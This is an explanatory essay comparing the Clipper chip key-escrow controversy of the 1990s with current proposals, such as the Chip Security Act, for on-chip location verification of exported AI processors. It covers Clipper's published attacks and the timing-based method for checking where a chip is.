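# What the encryption backdoor debates teach about hardware controls on AI chips

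## What is being compared, and who draws the comparison?

Hardware controls on AI chips, which researchers call hardware-enabled mechanisms (HEMs), are functions in a processor, its low-level software or its enclosure that report on how people use the processor or limit what they can do with it. The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require a check on where exported AI chips are. Opponents say that Washington tried something similar with the Clipper chip, an encryption device for telephones with keys that the authorities could obtain. The US government introduced it in 1993 and gave it up within a few years. Supporters of the new controls reply that Clipper did a different job and that its failure is weak evidence about how the new controls would fare.

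### Keys and who holds them

Encryption scrambles a message so that an outsider who intercepts it cannot read it. The scrambling algorithm uses a secret number, called the key. Anyone who has the key can unscramble the message, and anyone else has to guess it. Each extra binary digit, or bit, doubles the number of possible keys, so a 40-bit key is one of about 1.1 trillion and a 56-bit key is one of about 72 quadrillion. In the 1990s, US officials wrote their export rules in terms of these key lengths.

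When a call is strongly encrypted, police who have a judge's permission to tap it may still be unable to understand what they record. Exceptional access is a built-in way for authorities to read encrypted data without the user's cooperation. One way to provide it is key escrow, in which a third party stores a copy of the key, or parts of it, for release to the authorities. The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (1993) explained how escrow would work for Clipper. Every device would have two keys, stored in two separate databases, and investigators with a court order would have to collect both.

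Officials liked escrow because it seemed to spare them a choice. Jarvis and Martin interviewed participants for *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, a history of the policy. Stewart Baker, then general counsel of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence service, recalled Vice President Al Gore saying that the other options all meant unsatisfying compromises, whereas escrow "elegantly addresses the issue". According to Jarvis and Martin, cryptologists broadly agreed that nobody could build such access without creating a weakness throughout the digital system.

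### AI chips and the machinery already in them

An AI chip is a data-centre processor for training or running large AI models, such as Nvidia's H100. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) exclude gaming cards and phone processors from the term in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. They argue that chips are easier to govern than the other ingredients of AI (data, algorithms and trained models), which are easy to copy and share. Chips are physical objects that officials can count and withhold. A large training run often needs thousands of them, drawing a great deal of power, and a handful of companies dominate key steps in making them.

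The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The aim, as AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) describes it, is to preserve an American technological lead and limit military uses of AI. The controls have been hard to enforce because exporters and officials had no reliable way to know who held a chip once it left the country, according to *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Smugglers exploit this gap on a large scale. Moving a controlled chip to a place or user that its licence does not allow is known as diversion.

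Proposals to close the gap from inside the chip rely on three pieces of existing technology. Firmware is the low-level software that starts a chip and runs its basic functions. The manufacturer signs each version with a secret number called the firmware signing key, and the chip accepts only firmware with a valid signature. The hardware root of trust, which checks the signature, is fixed circuitry with its own secret key that software loaded later cannot rewrite.

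Remote attestation builds on both. A remote party sends the chip a random number. The root of trust signs that number together with a record of the chip's current firmware and settings, and the remote party checks the signature against the manufacturer's records. The number is new each time, so nobody can pass off an old answer as a current one. The remote party learns which chip answered and the state of its software, without needing to learn anything about the customer's data.

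These mechanisms are already common. CNAS points out that iPhones use them to keep out unauthorised applications, Google uses them to confirm that nobody has tampered with chips in its data centres, and video-game companies use them against cheats. Clipper and these mechanisms both rely on secret keys, but for different purposes. An escrowed Clipper key would decrypt a conversation, whereas an attestation key identifies a chip and a firmware signing key lets its holder change what the chip does.

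### From Clipper to the Chip Security Act

The White House announced Clipper on 16 April 1993 as a voluntary programme. By 1996 the Clinton administration was promoting a looser arrangement, key recovery, in which a trusted party, sometimes inside the user's own organisation, could retrieve a key for the user or for the police. As an inducement, Gore announced on 1 October 1996 that companies could export 56-bit products for up to two years if they committed to building key recovery into later ones (BIS, *Statement of the Vice President*, 1996). The policy did not last, and on 12 January 2000 the Commerce Department announced that American companies could sell any encryption product to private customers abroad without a licence, in most cases after a single review. The USIS Washington File's *Clinton Administration Streamlines Encryption Rules* (2000) lists the exceptions, seven states that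 Washington accused of supporting terrorism.

Jarvis and Martin call this half-century of argument by its common name, the "crypto-wars". The argument resumed in October 2014, when James Comey, the director of the FBI, gave a speech at the Brookings Institution, *Going Dark* (2014), in response to Apple and Google saying that they would encrypt phones by default. The following year, fifteen specialists in computing and security recalled in *Keys Under Doormats* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2015) that law enforcement had made the same demand twenty years earlier and that the attempt had been abandoned.

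Proposals for hardware controls on AI chips date from about 2023. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) cites a May 2023 paper on verifying rules for large training runs by monitoring computation. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that administers these export controls, asked for hardware designs that could limit the training of dangerous models, and suggested that chips with such features might be exempt from the controls. Reports from CNAS and the RAND Corporation followed in January 2024. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the *Chip Security Act* (2025) in the U.S. Senate on 8 May 2025, and in November 2026 it was being considered for inclusion in the Senate's annual defence bill, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

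The two debates involve the same agency and a similar bargain. BIS, under the name it used until 2002, freed encryption exports in 2000. Gore promised easier exports to companies that built in key recovery, and the sponsors of the Chip Security Act offer the prospect of more flexible export rules for chips with approved mechanisms.

### Nvidia's case and the reply

In August 2025 David Reber, Nvidia's chief security officer, wrote *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, a blog post against proposals for hardware that could disable a chip remotely without its user's knowledge and consent. His engineering objection is that this hardware would create a single point of failure. Good security, he argues, layers many safeguards so that no one flaw can bring down a system, and a mandatory off switch would be such a flaw, "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". Governments and companies hurried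 to remove the processor vulnerabilities Spectre and Meltdown when researchers found them, and Reber thinks it perverse for the law to require a new one.

Reber uses Clipper as the historical evidence, calling it a "debacle" and making three criticisms: researchers found flaws that could let malicious parties tamper with the system, escrow created central weaknesses for adversaries to exploit, and the mere existence of government access undermined users' confidence. Reber also responds to the objection that people already accept remote wiping on their phones. Phone owners choose and control that feature, whereas a hardwired kill switch, Reber argues, is more like a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake.

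The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the advocacy arm of a research non-profit, supports the Act and answers Reber's title directly in *The Chip Security Act*. Nvidia does not want backdoors, kill switches or spyware, and the Action Fund replies, "Neither do we". It defends one mechanism, in which a trusted server signals to a chip and times the reply to locate the chip to within about 50 miles. It claims that this check differs from Clipper in three ways. The check needs only a software update, whereas Clipper needed new cryptographic hardware. Clipper gave the authorities the content of private communications, while the check has no access to what a chip computes. Clipper was also a classified programme with a secret algorithm, whereas companies would run the location checks themselves, openly, and notify the government only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering.

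The Action Fund also cites Nvidia in support, quoting Reber's remark that "software features, controlled by the user, are not hardware backdoors". The quotation omits the word "optional", which comes before "software features" in Reber's post. One point in dispute is whether a check required by law can still count as a feature the user controls.

Both parties have a stake. Nvidia sells the chips, and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund suggests that manufacturers resist tracking because they profit from every sale, wherever the chip ends up. But others besides Nvidia draw the comparison. Luke O'Grady of the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, which also campaigns against encryption backdoors, cites Clipper as a reason for lawmakers to think twice about the Act. Even people who favour hardware controls bring it up. CNAS treats Clipper as an early example of a bad HEM, and the security module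 in Apple's phones and laptops as an example of a good one. On that view, Clipper and the proposed chip controls are related, and the argument is about how to design such mechanisms.

### Why "backdoor" settles so little

Much of the dispute is over what counts as a backdoor. Everyone agrees that it is a way into a system that bypasses the system's normal protections, but people disagree about whether it has to be secret. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund defines a backdoor as "hidden, undocumented system access", which excludes a published location check. Yet it also describes Clipper as having "a built-in government backdoor", even though the White House announced Clipper's escrow system to the press on the first day and only the encryption algorithm was secret. Nvidia is inconsistent in the same way, since Reber condemns the "secret backdoor" but uses one that everybody knew about as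 the main example.

Comey had already tried to distinguish a front door from a back door in 2014. FedScoop quotes the FBI director as rejecting a back-door approach: "We want to use the front door, with clarity and ...". The American Civil Liberties Union rejected the distinction. It argued, PBS reported, that weakening a system for law enforcement also opens it to foreign governments and criminals, whatever the door is called. Comey's point concerned accountability, while the ACLU's concerned security. Openness affects whether the public can hold the authorities to account, but it does not by itself make an access method harder for criminals to exploit, so a method can pass one test and fail the other. Calling a chip control a backdoor, or denying that it is one, therefore does not establish whether it is secure or whether the public can hold those who use it to account.

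### Content, facts about use, and stopping use

It is more informative to compare controls by what they let their holders do. A control can reveal content, as Clipper did by letting whoever had the keys listen to calls. It can reveal facts about use, such as where a chip is, who has it, or how much computation it has performed. It can also stop or limit use by switching the chip off, slowing it down, or blocking certain jobs.

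A telephone with Clipper's escrowed keys worked as well as any other, since the scheme was not meant to stop use. The main proposals for AI chips do not aim to reveal content. Location verification discloses information about the chip's location. An operating licence, a signed and expiring permission without which a chip stops or slows, can halt use while disclosing very little. This distinction also shows that Reber and the Action Fund are discussing different controls. Reber's post is about remote disablement and never mentions location checks, while the Action Fund's reply defends location checks and disowns remote disablement.

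Critics had some reason to conflate the two. The bill Cotton introduced immediately required only location verification, but it also would have required the Secretary of Commerce to study "workload verification methods", which concern facts about use, and ways to "modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips, which means stopping use. O'Grady read the second item as a precursor to a kill switch. A July 2025 redraft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), dropped both items from the list of required studies. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) also omits them from its list, though it keeps a catch-all for any other method the Secretary thinks appropriate.

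Both later texts include a rule of interpretation that nobody may read the Act as directing the Secretary to require a mechanism that hinders a chip's functioning, such as a kill switch or a geofence (a function that disables a chip outside a permitted area). The Action Fund relies on this clause when it tells readers that the Act forbids kill switches, but the clause is weaker than a prohibition.

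The boundaries between the categories can also blur. A count of the operations a chip has performed shows only how much it was used, but a sufficiently detailed record would begin to disclose the work itself. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that on-chip governance that examined computations for malicious use would be at least a mandatory security vulnerability, and at worst a backdoor for surveillance of all AI computing on those chips. Other classifications divide the field by purpose. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, sorts twenty mechanisms into monitoring, verification and enforcement, and Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, separate checks on a chip's location from checks on its user and on its use. Those schemes suit a regulator choosing tools, but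 the comparison with Clipper depends on the power that a control hands over, because a thief or a dishonest official would get the same power.

### Five tests for the comparison

How much of Clipper's history carries over depends on five things, and the answer may differ from one kind of control to another.

One risk is outside attack, in which somebody other than the authorities takes over the control. Reber's case depends heavily on whether this can happen, as does the Action Fund's claim that a software check on existing attestation features adds no new hardware vulnerability. Another risk is evasion by the people the control is meant to bind. A criminal in 1993 could buy a different telephone scrambler, but a smuggler today wants the chip that carries the control, and will have it in hand with time to try to defeat the control.

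Abuse is the risk that whoever holds a control will use it beyond its stated purpose. The Action Fund stresses that companies would keep the location data, but under every version of the bill the Secretary of Commerce could also maintain a record of each exported chip's location and current user.

Adoption was critical for Clipper because nobody had to buy it. A legal mandate would bind American manufacturers, but not customers who can buy elsewhere. Many of those customers are abroad, so a control on AI chips would also need foreign acceptance, which may be harder to win than it was for Clipper. The White House presented Clipper as a product for Americans first and left wider export for later review. The 2026 text of the Chip Security Act exempts chips inside the United States, so the users subject to the control would be in other countries.

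## How did the Clipper chip work, and what was wrong with it?

In 1992 AT&T announced the TSD-3600, a telephone scrambler that plugged in between a phone's handset and its base. It encrypted calls with DES, the US government's standard cipher, and officials worried that criminals would use the device to defeat wiretaps. Matt Blaze, who worked at AT&T's Bell Laboratories at the time, recalls in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (2011) that the NSA hurriedly designed a replacement, built around the Clipper chip, that would let police decrypt calls, and that the government agreed to buy a large number of the new devices in return for AT&T's cooperation.

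The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that sets technical standards, set out the rules for the chip in its *Escrowed Encryption Standard* (1994). The standard covers voice, fax and data on telephone lines but omits the cipher and the method of building the police access field, because both were secret. *Key Escrowing Today* (September 1994), by Dorothy Denning and Miles Smid, gives a fuller account. Denning was a computer scientist who had reviewed the system for the government, and Smid managed the escrow programme at NIST.

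### The cipher and the split key

Clipper scrambled calls with Skipjack, a cipher designed by the NSA. Skipjack encrypts 64 bits at a time through 32 rounds of mixing, controlled by an 80-bit key. An attacker trying every key would have to try about 17 million times as many as with DES, which has 56-bit keys.

Each chip also had an 80-bit key of its own, the unit key, which never encrypted a call. Its only purpose was to protect the copy of each call's key that the police might later want. Chips came out of manufacture blank, and the contractor Mykotronx wrote the unit keys onto them in a guarded facility, at about 120 chips an hour. Two government bodies acted as escrow agents, NIST and a division of the Treasury, and an officer from each had to be in the room. Each agent supplied a random number, each officer typed in some arbitrary characters, and a workstation used all of this to generate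 the keys. For every chip it produced two 80-bit parts such that

unit key = part A XOR part B

XOR, or "exclusive or", compares two strings bit by bit and gives 0 where they agree and 1 where they differ. If part A begins 1011 and part B begins 0110, the unit key begins 1101. A thief who steals part A learns nothing about the unit key. All sixteen combinations of its first four bits are still equally likely, because each would follow from a different part B, and every part B is equally likely. The same is true of the full 80 bits. If the agents had instead cut the key in two and kept 40 bits each, a thief with one half would have had only about a trillion keys left to try.

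The officers took the encrypted parts away on floppy disks and kept them in safes that needed two people to open. The standard called for each part to be "independently generated", but in the interim system that Denning and Smid describe, one workstation generated both parts and temporarily held the whole unit key. Splitting the key therefore protected it only after the officers had run a program to erase the workstation's memory and files.

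### What travelled with a call

When two people with Clipper phones pressed the button for a secure call, their devices exchanged public values to create a new 80-bit session key for that call. An eavesdropper could not work out the key from those values. The devices then used the key with the Skipjack algorithm to encrypt speech in both directions.

Each chip also sent a law enforcement access field (LEAF), a block of 128 bits with three fields.

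| Field | Size | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Unit identifier | 32 bits | The chip's serial number |
| Encrypted session key | 80 bits | The key for this call, encrypted with the unit key |
| Checksum | 16 bits | A value calculated from the session key and other data, to expose tampering |

Before sending the block, the chip encrypted all of it again with the family key, which was the same in every chip that could talk to the others:

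LEAF = encrypt with family key (unit identifier, encrypted session key, checksum)

The receiving phone did not need the LEAF to decrypt the call, since it already had the session key. But the designers built the chip to decrypt nothing until it received a LEAF with a correct checksum. If a caller left the LEAF out, an ordinary Clipper phone could not decrypt the call.

### What the police had to present

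Police who encountered Clipper encryption on a lawful wiretap would pass the call through a decrypt processor, a PC with a special circuit board. The processor used the family key to remove the outer layer of the LEAF and displayed the chip's serial number. The agency then sent both escrow agents a certification that identified the investigators, stated the wiretap's legal authority and duration, and listed the serial numbers of the chip and the decrypt processor. A government attorney had to confirm that the wiretap was lawful.

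Escrow officers would bring the two parts of the unit key to the listening site by hand and load them into the processor, which combined them. The processor then used the unit key to decrypt the session key, and the session key to decrypt the call. One party's unit key was enough to hear both sides, since both used the same session key.

The session key changed with every call, but the unit key was permanent. Once the police had the unit key, they could decrypt anything they had recorded from that chip and anything it sent later. The rules required them to erase the key by the end of the authorised period and confirm to the agents that they had done so. According to Denning and Smid, the agents had not released a key for a real investigation as of mid-1994.

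### Blaze's experiment

Most early criticism of Clipper was about the secret cipher or whether the agencies deserved trust. Blaze tested a narrower part of the design, the way the chip forced people to send the LEAF. The NSA gave him samples of a prototype plug-in card for computers, then called Tessera, and agreed that he could publish his findings. The card contained Capstone, a more elaborate version of Clipper. Unlike a Clipper telephone, the card let a computer send data straight to the chip and read the response.

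For *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard*, Blaze (1994) connected the card to a Sun workstation through an external reader and used the standard software that came with it. He tested which altered LEAFs the chip would accept, without opening the chip or trying to break Skipjack. It rejected any LEAF with a single bit changed. It also rejected LEAFs left over from an earlier session key, so the checksum evidently depended on the current key.

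The weakness lay in what a receiving chip could know. It did not have the sender's unit key, so it could not look inside the encrypted session key to see whether the right key was there. It could check only the checksum, and 16 bits have just 2^16, or 65,536, possible values. A random string of 128 bits therefore had one chance in 65,536 of passing as a valid LEAF. A cheat could try random strings on his own chip until one passed, and then send that one. Each trial took Blaze's equipment about 38 milliseconds, so the expected time was

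65,536 × 0.038 seconds ≈ 2,490 seconds ≈ 42 minutes

The work divides easily among several cards, and with 60 of them the expected time falls to about 42 seconds. Police who decrypted a LEAF of this kind would find a correct checksum next to a meaningless serial number and a meaningless key. Blaze built a file-encryption program that used the trick. It took 30 to 50 minutes longer to encrypt a file, mostly out of the user's sight, and otherwise worked just like the version that obeyed the rules. (Ken Shirriff had pointed out the possibility on a Usenet newsgroup in January 1994, and Blaze credits him with it.)

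If both parties were willing to cheat, they did not need the search. The receiver's chip could generate a LEAF for the shared session key and load it back into itself, so the sender did not have to transmit one. The two chips would then have different starting values, but in some of Skipjack's modes of operation this garbles only the first block of a message, so the sender could begin with a dummy block.

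Blaze's methods let users keep the strong cipher while blocking the government's access through escrow, but they did not let outsiders read calls or forge messages. He remarked that users who bypassed the escrow were in one sense safer than those who didn't, because their calls no longer carried a copy of the key.

Nvidia's 2025 post gives a different impression. It refers to "fundamental flaws" that could let "malicious parties" tamper with "the software". In Blaze's attack, the malicious party was the device's owner and the victim was the police. The mention of software has some basis, because Blaze noted that a cheating system needed little more than modified software on the user's own computer. But a reader of the post would probably conclude that Clipper had exposed its users to attack, and Blaze's experiment is not evidence of that. Nvidia's separate complaint, that escrow created central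 targets, is about the stored keys. Blaze agreed in 2011 that a growing database of keys would have attracted eavesdroppers, but he had not tested its security.

### The government's reply

NIST (1994) responded in June, after the *New York Times* had put the story on its front page. It said the chip's designers had fully understood this kind of attack and accepted it as part of a compromise. Industry engineers had opposed any checksum, because on a noisy line one wrong bit in the LEAF could stop a call from connecting. They agreed to one on condition that the LEAF stayed within 128 bits. The encrypted session key took up 80 bits, and the designers increased the serial number from 25 bits to 32 so that several manufacturers could make the chips. That left 16 bits for the checksum.

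Adding those seven extra bits to the checksum would have made Blaze's search 128 times as long, or about 3.7 days on one card, although 60 cards would still have finished in an hour and a half. Blaze suggested a larger change that kept the LEAF at 128 bits. The chip could leave 16 bits of the session key out of the LEAF and use the space for a 32-bit checksum. The police could recover the missing bits by trial in a few seconds with suitable hardware. At 38 milliseconds a trial, someone trying to forge a LEAF with one card would then need about five years.

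NIST also argued that few people would bother with the attack, because it was too slow for a telephone call and somebody set on avoiding the police could more easily buy a device without escrow or encrypt the call a second time. Denning and Smid added that AT&T's phone had no external connection for testing LEAFs and timed out if a valid one did not arrive quickly. These arguments are a persuasive defence of the telephone against Blaze's search, which Blaze himself thought impractical for live calls. They are much weaker for electronic mail and stored files, where a delay of 42 minutes may not matter, and the government was planning to use the card for secure mail.

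The government promised a different remedy for the card. Production versions could count faulty LEAFs and pause or lock up after too many. Blaze had already warned that an adversary who could inject noise into somebody's line could trigger such a lock. While his search had harmed only the wiretappers, the lock would have let strangers disable an honest user's device.

### Borrowed LEAFs

In 1995, *Escrow Encryption Systems Visited*, by the cryptographers Frankel and Yung, described an attack that could hurt honest users. A LEAF identifies a chip, but nothing ties it to the chip that encrypted the message. Frankel and Yung called their method squeezing and tested it on two Clipper chips mounted on a board at GTE Laboratories.

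Suppose a criminal has an encrypted conversation with an honest person. The criminal's device now has the session key, which both sides need, and the honest person's LEAF. The criminal then uses the same session key to talk to somebody else and attaches the borrowed LEAF. The third party's chip accepts it because the checksum is correct for that key. However, the checksum also depended on the starting value for the encryption, and a chip that was encrypting always chose its own. Frankel and Yung got around this by running the chip in decryption mode, where they could load the borrowed starting value and LEAF together. They gave it a string of zeros to decrypt, which made it output the stream of bits that Clipper would have combined with the message, and then combined that stream with the message themselves.

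Police tapping the criminal would see the honest person's serial number. To read the conversation, they would have to obtain that person's unit key, which would also let them read the honest person's own calls. Frankel and Yung imagined a criminal organisation opening a premium-rate telephone line to collect LEAFs from callers. They also expected that the serial number might be used in court to implicate somebody who was not involved or give a false alibi to somebody who was.

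The attack was easiest when the criminal could dictate the session key. AT&T's phone used a kind of key agreement in which both sides contribute to the key, so the person at the other end of the second call would have to be an accomplice.

Two accomplices could also use a variant to hide their own calls. They would calculate a second key from the session key and have the sender's chip make a valid LEAF for the second key. They would send that LEAF with the call, and the receiver would replace it with one for the real session key before decrypting. Police who opened the LEAF they intercepted would find a real serial number, a correct checksum and a key that would not decrypt the call. Neither a longer checksum nor a counter would have stopped this, since no chip ever received a faulty LEAF. The variant also worked in real time, so NIST's point that the search was too slow for telephones did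 not help against two people who were both prepared to cheat. The remaining argument was that such people could use another cipher anyway, which Denning and Smid had given as their reason for worrying less about them.

Frankel and Yung thought a better design could have prevented the borrowing. If the chips had calculated the session key partly from the identities of the sender and receiver, inside the tamper-resistant hardware, a LEAF would have been useless between any other pair. To stop the accomplices' variant, the chips would also have had to authenticate the messages and their senders and receivers, which would have required considerable processing.

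### A secret design and its reviewers

The government kept Skipjack secret partly to protect the escrow. The privacy of a call depended only on the secrecy of its key. Denning and Smid explain that anyone who knew the cipher could have built it into a product without a LEAF. Anyone who also knew the family key and how a chip made its LEAFs could have built a product that worked with ordinary Clipper phones in real time without giving the police access. Police access therefore depended on keeping the design secret, which is why Clipper had to be a tamper-resistant chip rather than a program.

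It also meant that most specialists could not examine the design. NIST invited eleven outside experts to study Skipjack if they would get security clearances and keep the details secret. Six declined, as Gomes (1993) reported in *Critics Belittle Data Security Probe*. The five who accepted included Denning and David Maher of AT&T, who was working on using the chip in AT&T's phone. They first met on 21 June 1993 and reported on 28 July.

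In *SKIPJACK Review Interim Report*, Brickell, Denning and colleagues (1993) acknowledged that they did not have time for a review on the scale of the NSA's own, which would have taken many person-years. They mostly examined how the agency had designed and tested the cipher, and added some tests of their own, several of them on an NSA supercomputer. They found no significant risk of a shortcut that would break Skipjack faster than trying every key. They assumed that the price of computing would halve every eighteen months. At that rate, it would be 24 × 1.5 = 36 years before trying every Skipjack key cost as little as trying every DES key did in 1993, because Skipjack's keys are 24 bits longer. They also concluded that the cipher would be just as strong if its design were public.

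The panel put off its findings on the rest of the system to a later report because parts of it, particularly the escrow arrangements, were still being designed. NSA staff had briefed the five reviewers on the LEAF, but the panel's published verdict covered only the cipher, and the flaws that Blaze, Frankel and Yung found were all in the LEAF. Before the review finished, Jim Bidzos, whose company sold a competing encryption product, had correctly complained to Gomes that it would cover only part of Clipper.

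The public had less information than the panel. When NIST approved the standard in February 1994, it acknowledged that three industry organisations and 164 individuals had said they lacked the technical and operational information to comment fully. Seven federal organisations, 19 industry organisations and 213 individuals were concerned that NIST had proposed the standard before the government announced the details of the escrow system. Frankel and Yung later raised the more basic problem that users cannot check whether a chip runs the correct algorithm if the algorithm is secret.

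The secrecy was partial. The NSA lent hardware to Blaze, a critic, went over his results with him and let him publish, and he thanked its staff for their openness. But he still had to infer the LEAF's behaviour from the outside, and his demonstration came out more than a year after the White House announced the chip.

### What declassification revealed

On 23 June 1998, after Clipper had been abandoned, the Pentagon announced that the NSA was declassifying Skipjack. According to the Department of Defense's *Encryption Formulas Declassified* (1998), this was the first time the agency had released such information. The stated reason was to let companies write software that would work with Fortezza, the new name for the Tessera card. But the security writer Bruce Schneier wrote in Schneier on Security that the NSA was covering for a mistake. He also wrote there, in *The 1998 Crypto Year-in-Review*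 (1998), that the agency wanted Fortezza in software and had no other way to get it.

Within a day of seeing Skipjack's design, cryptographers outside the government could break a version with 16 of its 32 rounds faster than by trying every key (Biham, Biryukov and colleagues, 1998, *Initial Observations on the SkipJack Encryption Algorithm*). A week later, *Cryptanalysis of SkipJack-3XOR in 2^20 time using 2^9 chosen plaintexts* (Biham, Biryukov and colleagues, 1998) showed that with three of the cipher's 320 XOR operations removed, a personal computer could break it in seconds, given the encrypted form of about 500 messages of the attacker's choosing. *Cryptanalysis of Skipjack Reduced to 31 Rounds Using Impossible Differentials* (Biham, Biryukov and Shamir, 2005) later described an attack on 31 of the 32 rounds.

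None of these attacks breaks Skipjack as the NSA built it, so the 1993 panel's main conclusion still held. But the panel had not indicated how small the security margin was, and outsiders discovered it within about a week of being able to read the design. The release covered only Skipjack and a key-exchange algorithm, not the method for making a LEAF, which was the part of Clipper that had failed.

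## How can the location of an AI chip be checked?

Supporters of the Chip Security Act usually have in mind a method that times a chip's reply to a message to work out how far away the chip can be. Engineers call this delay-based or ping-based location verification, after the "ping", a short message that one computer sends to another to time the reply. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 proposal from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), rated delay-based schemes the most promising approach. A later outline with the same title is unsigned, but it draws on interviews with seven academics and describes how a working system would run.

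### Timing a signed reply

The system needs landmark servers, which are trusted computers at known locations. An operator could rent them from cloud companies. When a chip contacts one landmark over an encrypted connection, that landmark sends the chip's network address to other landmarks near where the chip is supposed to be, and each of them runs the same test.

The test adds timing to remote attestation. The landmark notes the time and sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key that no other device has. The landmark notes the time again when the signature arrives. Both readings come from the landmark's clock, so the chip's owner can't alter them by changing the time on the chip's server.

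Because the number is new each time, a chip cannot send its answer early to seem closer than it is. Clipper's LEAF had no such safeguard, so Frankel and Yung could reuse a LEAF from an honest person's call.

Most AI chips are too specialised to run the exchange alone, so the server's ordinary processor, the CPU, handles the messages and the AI chip only signs them. The outline therefore requires that the CPU be unable to copy the key or sign on the AI chip's behalf. If it could, the test would locate the CPU, and the AI chip might be somewhere else.

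### From time to distance

Suppose the exchange takes a time t and signals travel at a speed v. The signal covered at most v × t, and that includes the journey out and the journey back. The distance d between the landmark and the chip is therefore at most half of it:

d ≤ v × t / 2

Light in optical fibre travels about 200 km per millisecond (ms). If a server sends the chip a number to sign and receives the reply 10 ms later, the signal has travelled at most 2,000 km there and back, so the chip is within 1,000 km of the server. It is probably a good deal closer, since signing the number and passing through network equipment take up part of the 10 ms.

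Suppose the landmark is in Singapore and the chip should be in a Malaysian data centre. The Chinese island of Hainan is nearly 2,000 km from Singapore, so a signal through fibre would take almost 20 ms to get there and back. A reply within 10 ms rules out Hainan and the Chinese mainland beyond it. A smuggler could get a faster signal with a radio or satellite link, because light travels at about 300 km per millisecond through air or space. A cautious operator would assume that speed, and a 10 ms reply would then put the chip within 1,500 km of Singapore, which still rules out the mainland.

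| Round trip | Greatest distance through fibre | Greatest distance at full light speed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 ms | 100 km | 150 km |
| 10 ms | 1,000 km | 1,500 km |
| 50 ms | 5,000 km | 7,500 km |
| 200 ms | 20,000 km (anywhere on Earth) | Anywhere on Earth |

One landmark places the chip somewhere inside a circle. A second landmark gives another circle, and the chip must be where the two overlap. If the landmarks are 1,500 km apart and each gets a reply in 10 ms, the overlap is a lens about 500 km wide and 1,300 km long, roughly a seventh the area of either circle. A third landmark off to one side would shrink the overlap further.

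Real networks seldom carry signals in a straight line, and detours make the circles bigger. Where infrastructure is poor, internet providers may send domestic traffic through another country. Suppose a chip and a landmark are in the same city, but the provider connects them through an exchange 1,000 km away. Each message then travels 2,000 km, and the round trip takes 20 ms. This shows only that the chip is within 2,000 km of the landmark, which is true but not very useful. Temporary congestion also makes the circles bigger, so each landmark repeats the test, typically 20 times, and keeps the shortest time. The outline also recommends putting landmarks in data centres with direct connections to the providers that chip owners use.

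The landmarks can also refine the estimate by timing one another. Because the distances between them are known, the operator can plot distance against delay and draw a curve that about 95 per cent of the measurements fall below. Using this curve to set the greatest likely distance for each delay gives much smaller circles than using the speed of light. However, the chip is no longer guaranteed to be inside them, because in about one measurement in twenty the true distance is greater than the curve allows. To avoid accusing honest owners, under the outline the operator would compare results over hours or days and flag a chip only when the suspicious readings form a consistent pattern.

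### Near, but never far

The delay before a chip replies to a landmark can prove that the chip is nearby but not that it is far away, because a chip can wait before replying but cannot reply sooner than a signal can make the journey. A reply after 30 ms might come from a chip 3,000 km away, or from one in the next building that waited before answering. Erich Grunewald of IAPS made the first point in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, saying that officials "can rule out that the chip is further away".

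Slow replies are ambiguous, but this matters less for export controls because officials mainly want to confirm that chips are still in permitted countries, which a quick reply can do. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) similarly describes location checks as a cheap way for owners to show that they still have their chips. A slow reply, or none, is only a reason to investigate, since a chip in Shanghai may look the same as one in Kuala Lumpur behind a misconfigured firewall. A smuggler also gains little by slowing the replies down. As AI Frontiers points out, this produces a wide range of possible locations, perhaps the whole globe, which could itself alert the regulator.

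The location check is reliable only if the chip's signing key stays secret. Suppose a smuggler moves a chip from Kuala Lumpur to Shanghai and leaves an ordinary computer behind to respond in its place. If the key exists only inside the chip, the computer has to forward each random number to Shanghai and wait for the signature. The two cities are about 3,800 km apart, so the round trip through fibre adds at least 38 ms, and the landmark can no longer confirm that the chip is in Malaysia. If the smuggler has a copy of the key, the computer can sign the numbers itself, and the chip will still appear to be in Kuala Lumpur.

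James Petrie, a compute security specialist at the Future of Life Institute, told AI Frontiers that, according to Nvidia's public documents, the key that identifies a chip is stored on the die (the silicon that holds the chip's circuits), where it is hard to get at. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, are more wary of relying on a stored key, because someone with the chip might extract it. They propose recognising each chip by characteristics of its hardware instead, and in small-scale tests their method re-identified chips with up to 100 per cent accuracy.

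### Why GPS does not serve

Satellite positioning is far more precise outdoors than delay measurement, but GPS signals are weak and often fail to get through the walls of a data centre. They are also easy to fake, because a nearby transmitter can imitate the satellites and make a receiver calculate the wrong position. A GPS receiver also has to report the position it calculates, so the regulator would be relying on equipment in the owner's hands, whereas the landmark makes the measurement in a delay-based check.

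*Location Verification for AI Chips* still includes satellites as a supporting method. Europe's Galileo system offers authenticated signals, which are harder to fake, and data centres near a sensitive border could install antennas to receive them, though this would require the owner's cooperation.

### How accurate is it?

The H100 prototype is the most direct evidence that a current AI chip can take part in such a check. Transformer reports a successful demonstration with H100s, using landmark servers on Google Cloud Run, a service that rents out computing by the job. This counts against the Semiconductor Industry Association's claim in March 2026, reported by Newsroom America, that the Act's tracking mandates are "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Transformer gives no accuracy figure, so the demonstration is evidence that the exchange works, but not of how precisely it can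 locate a chip.

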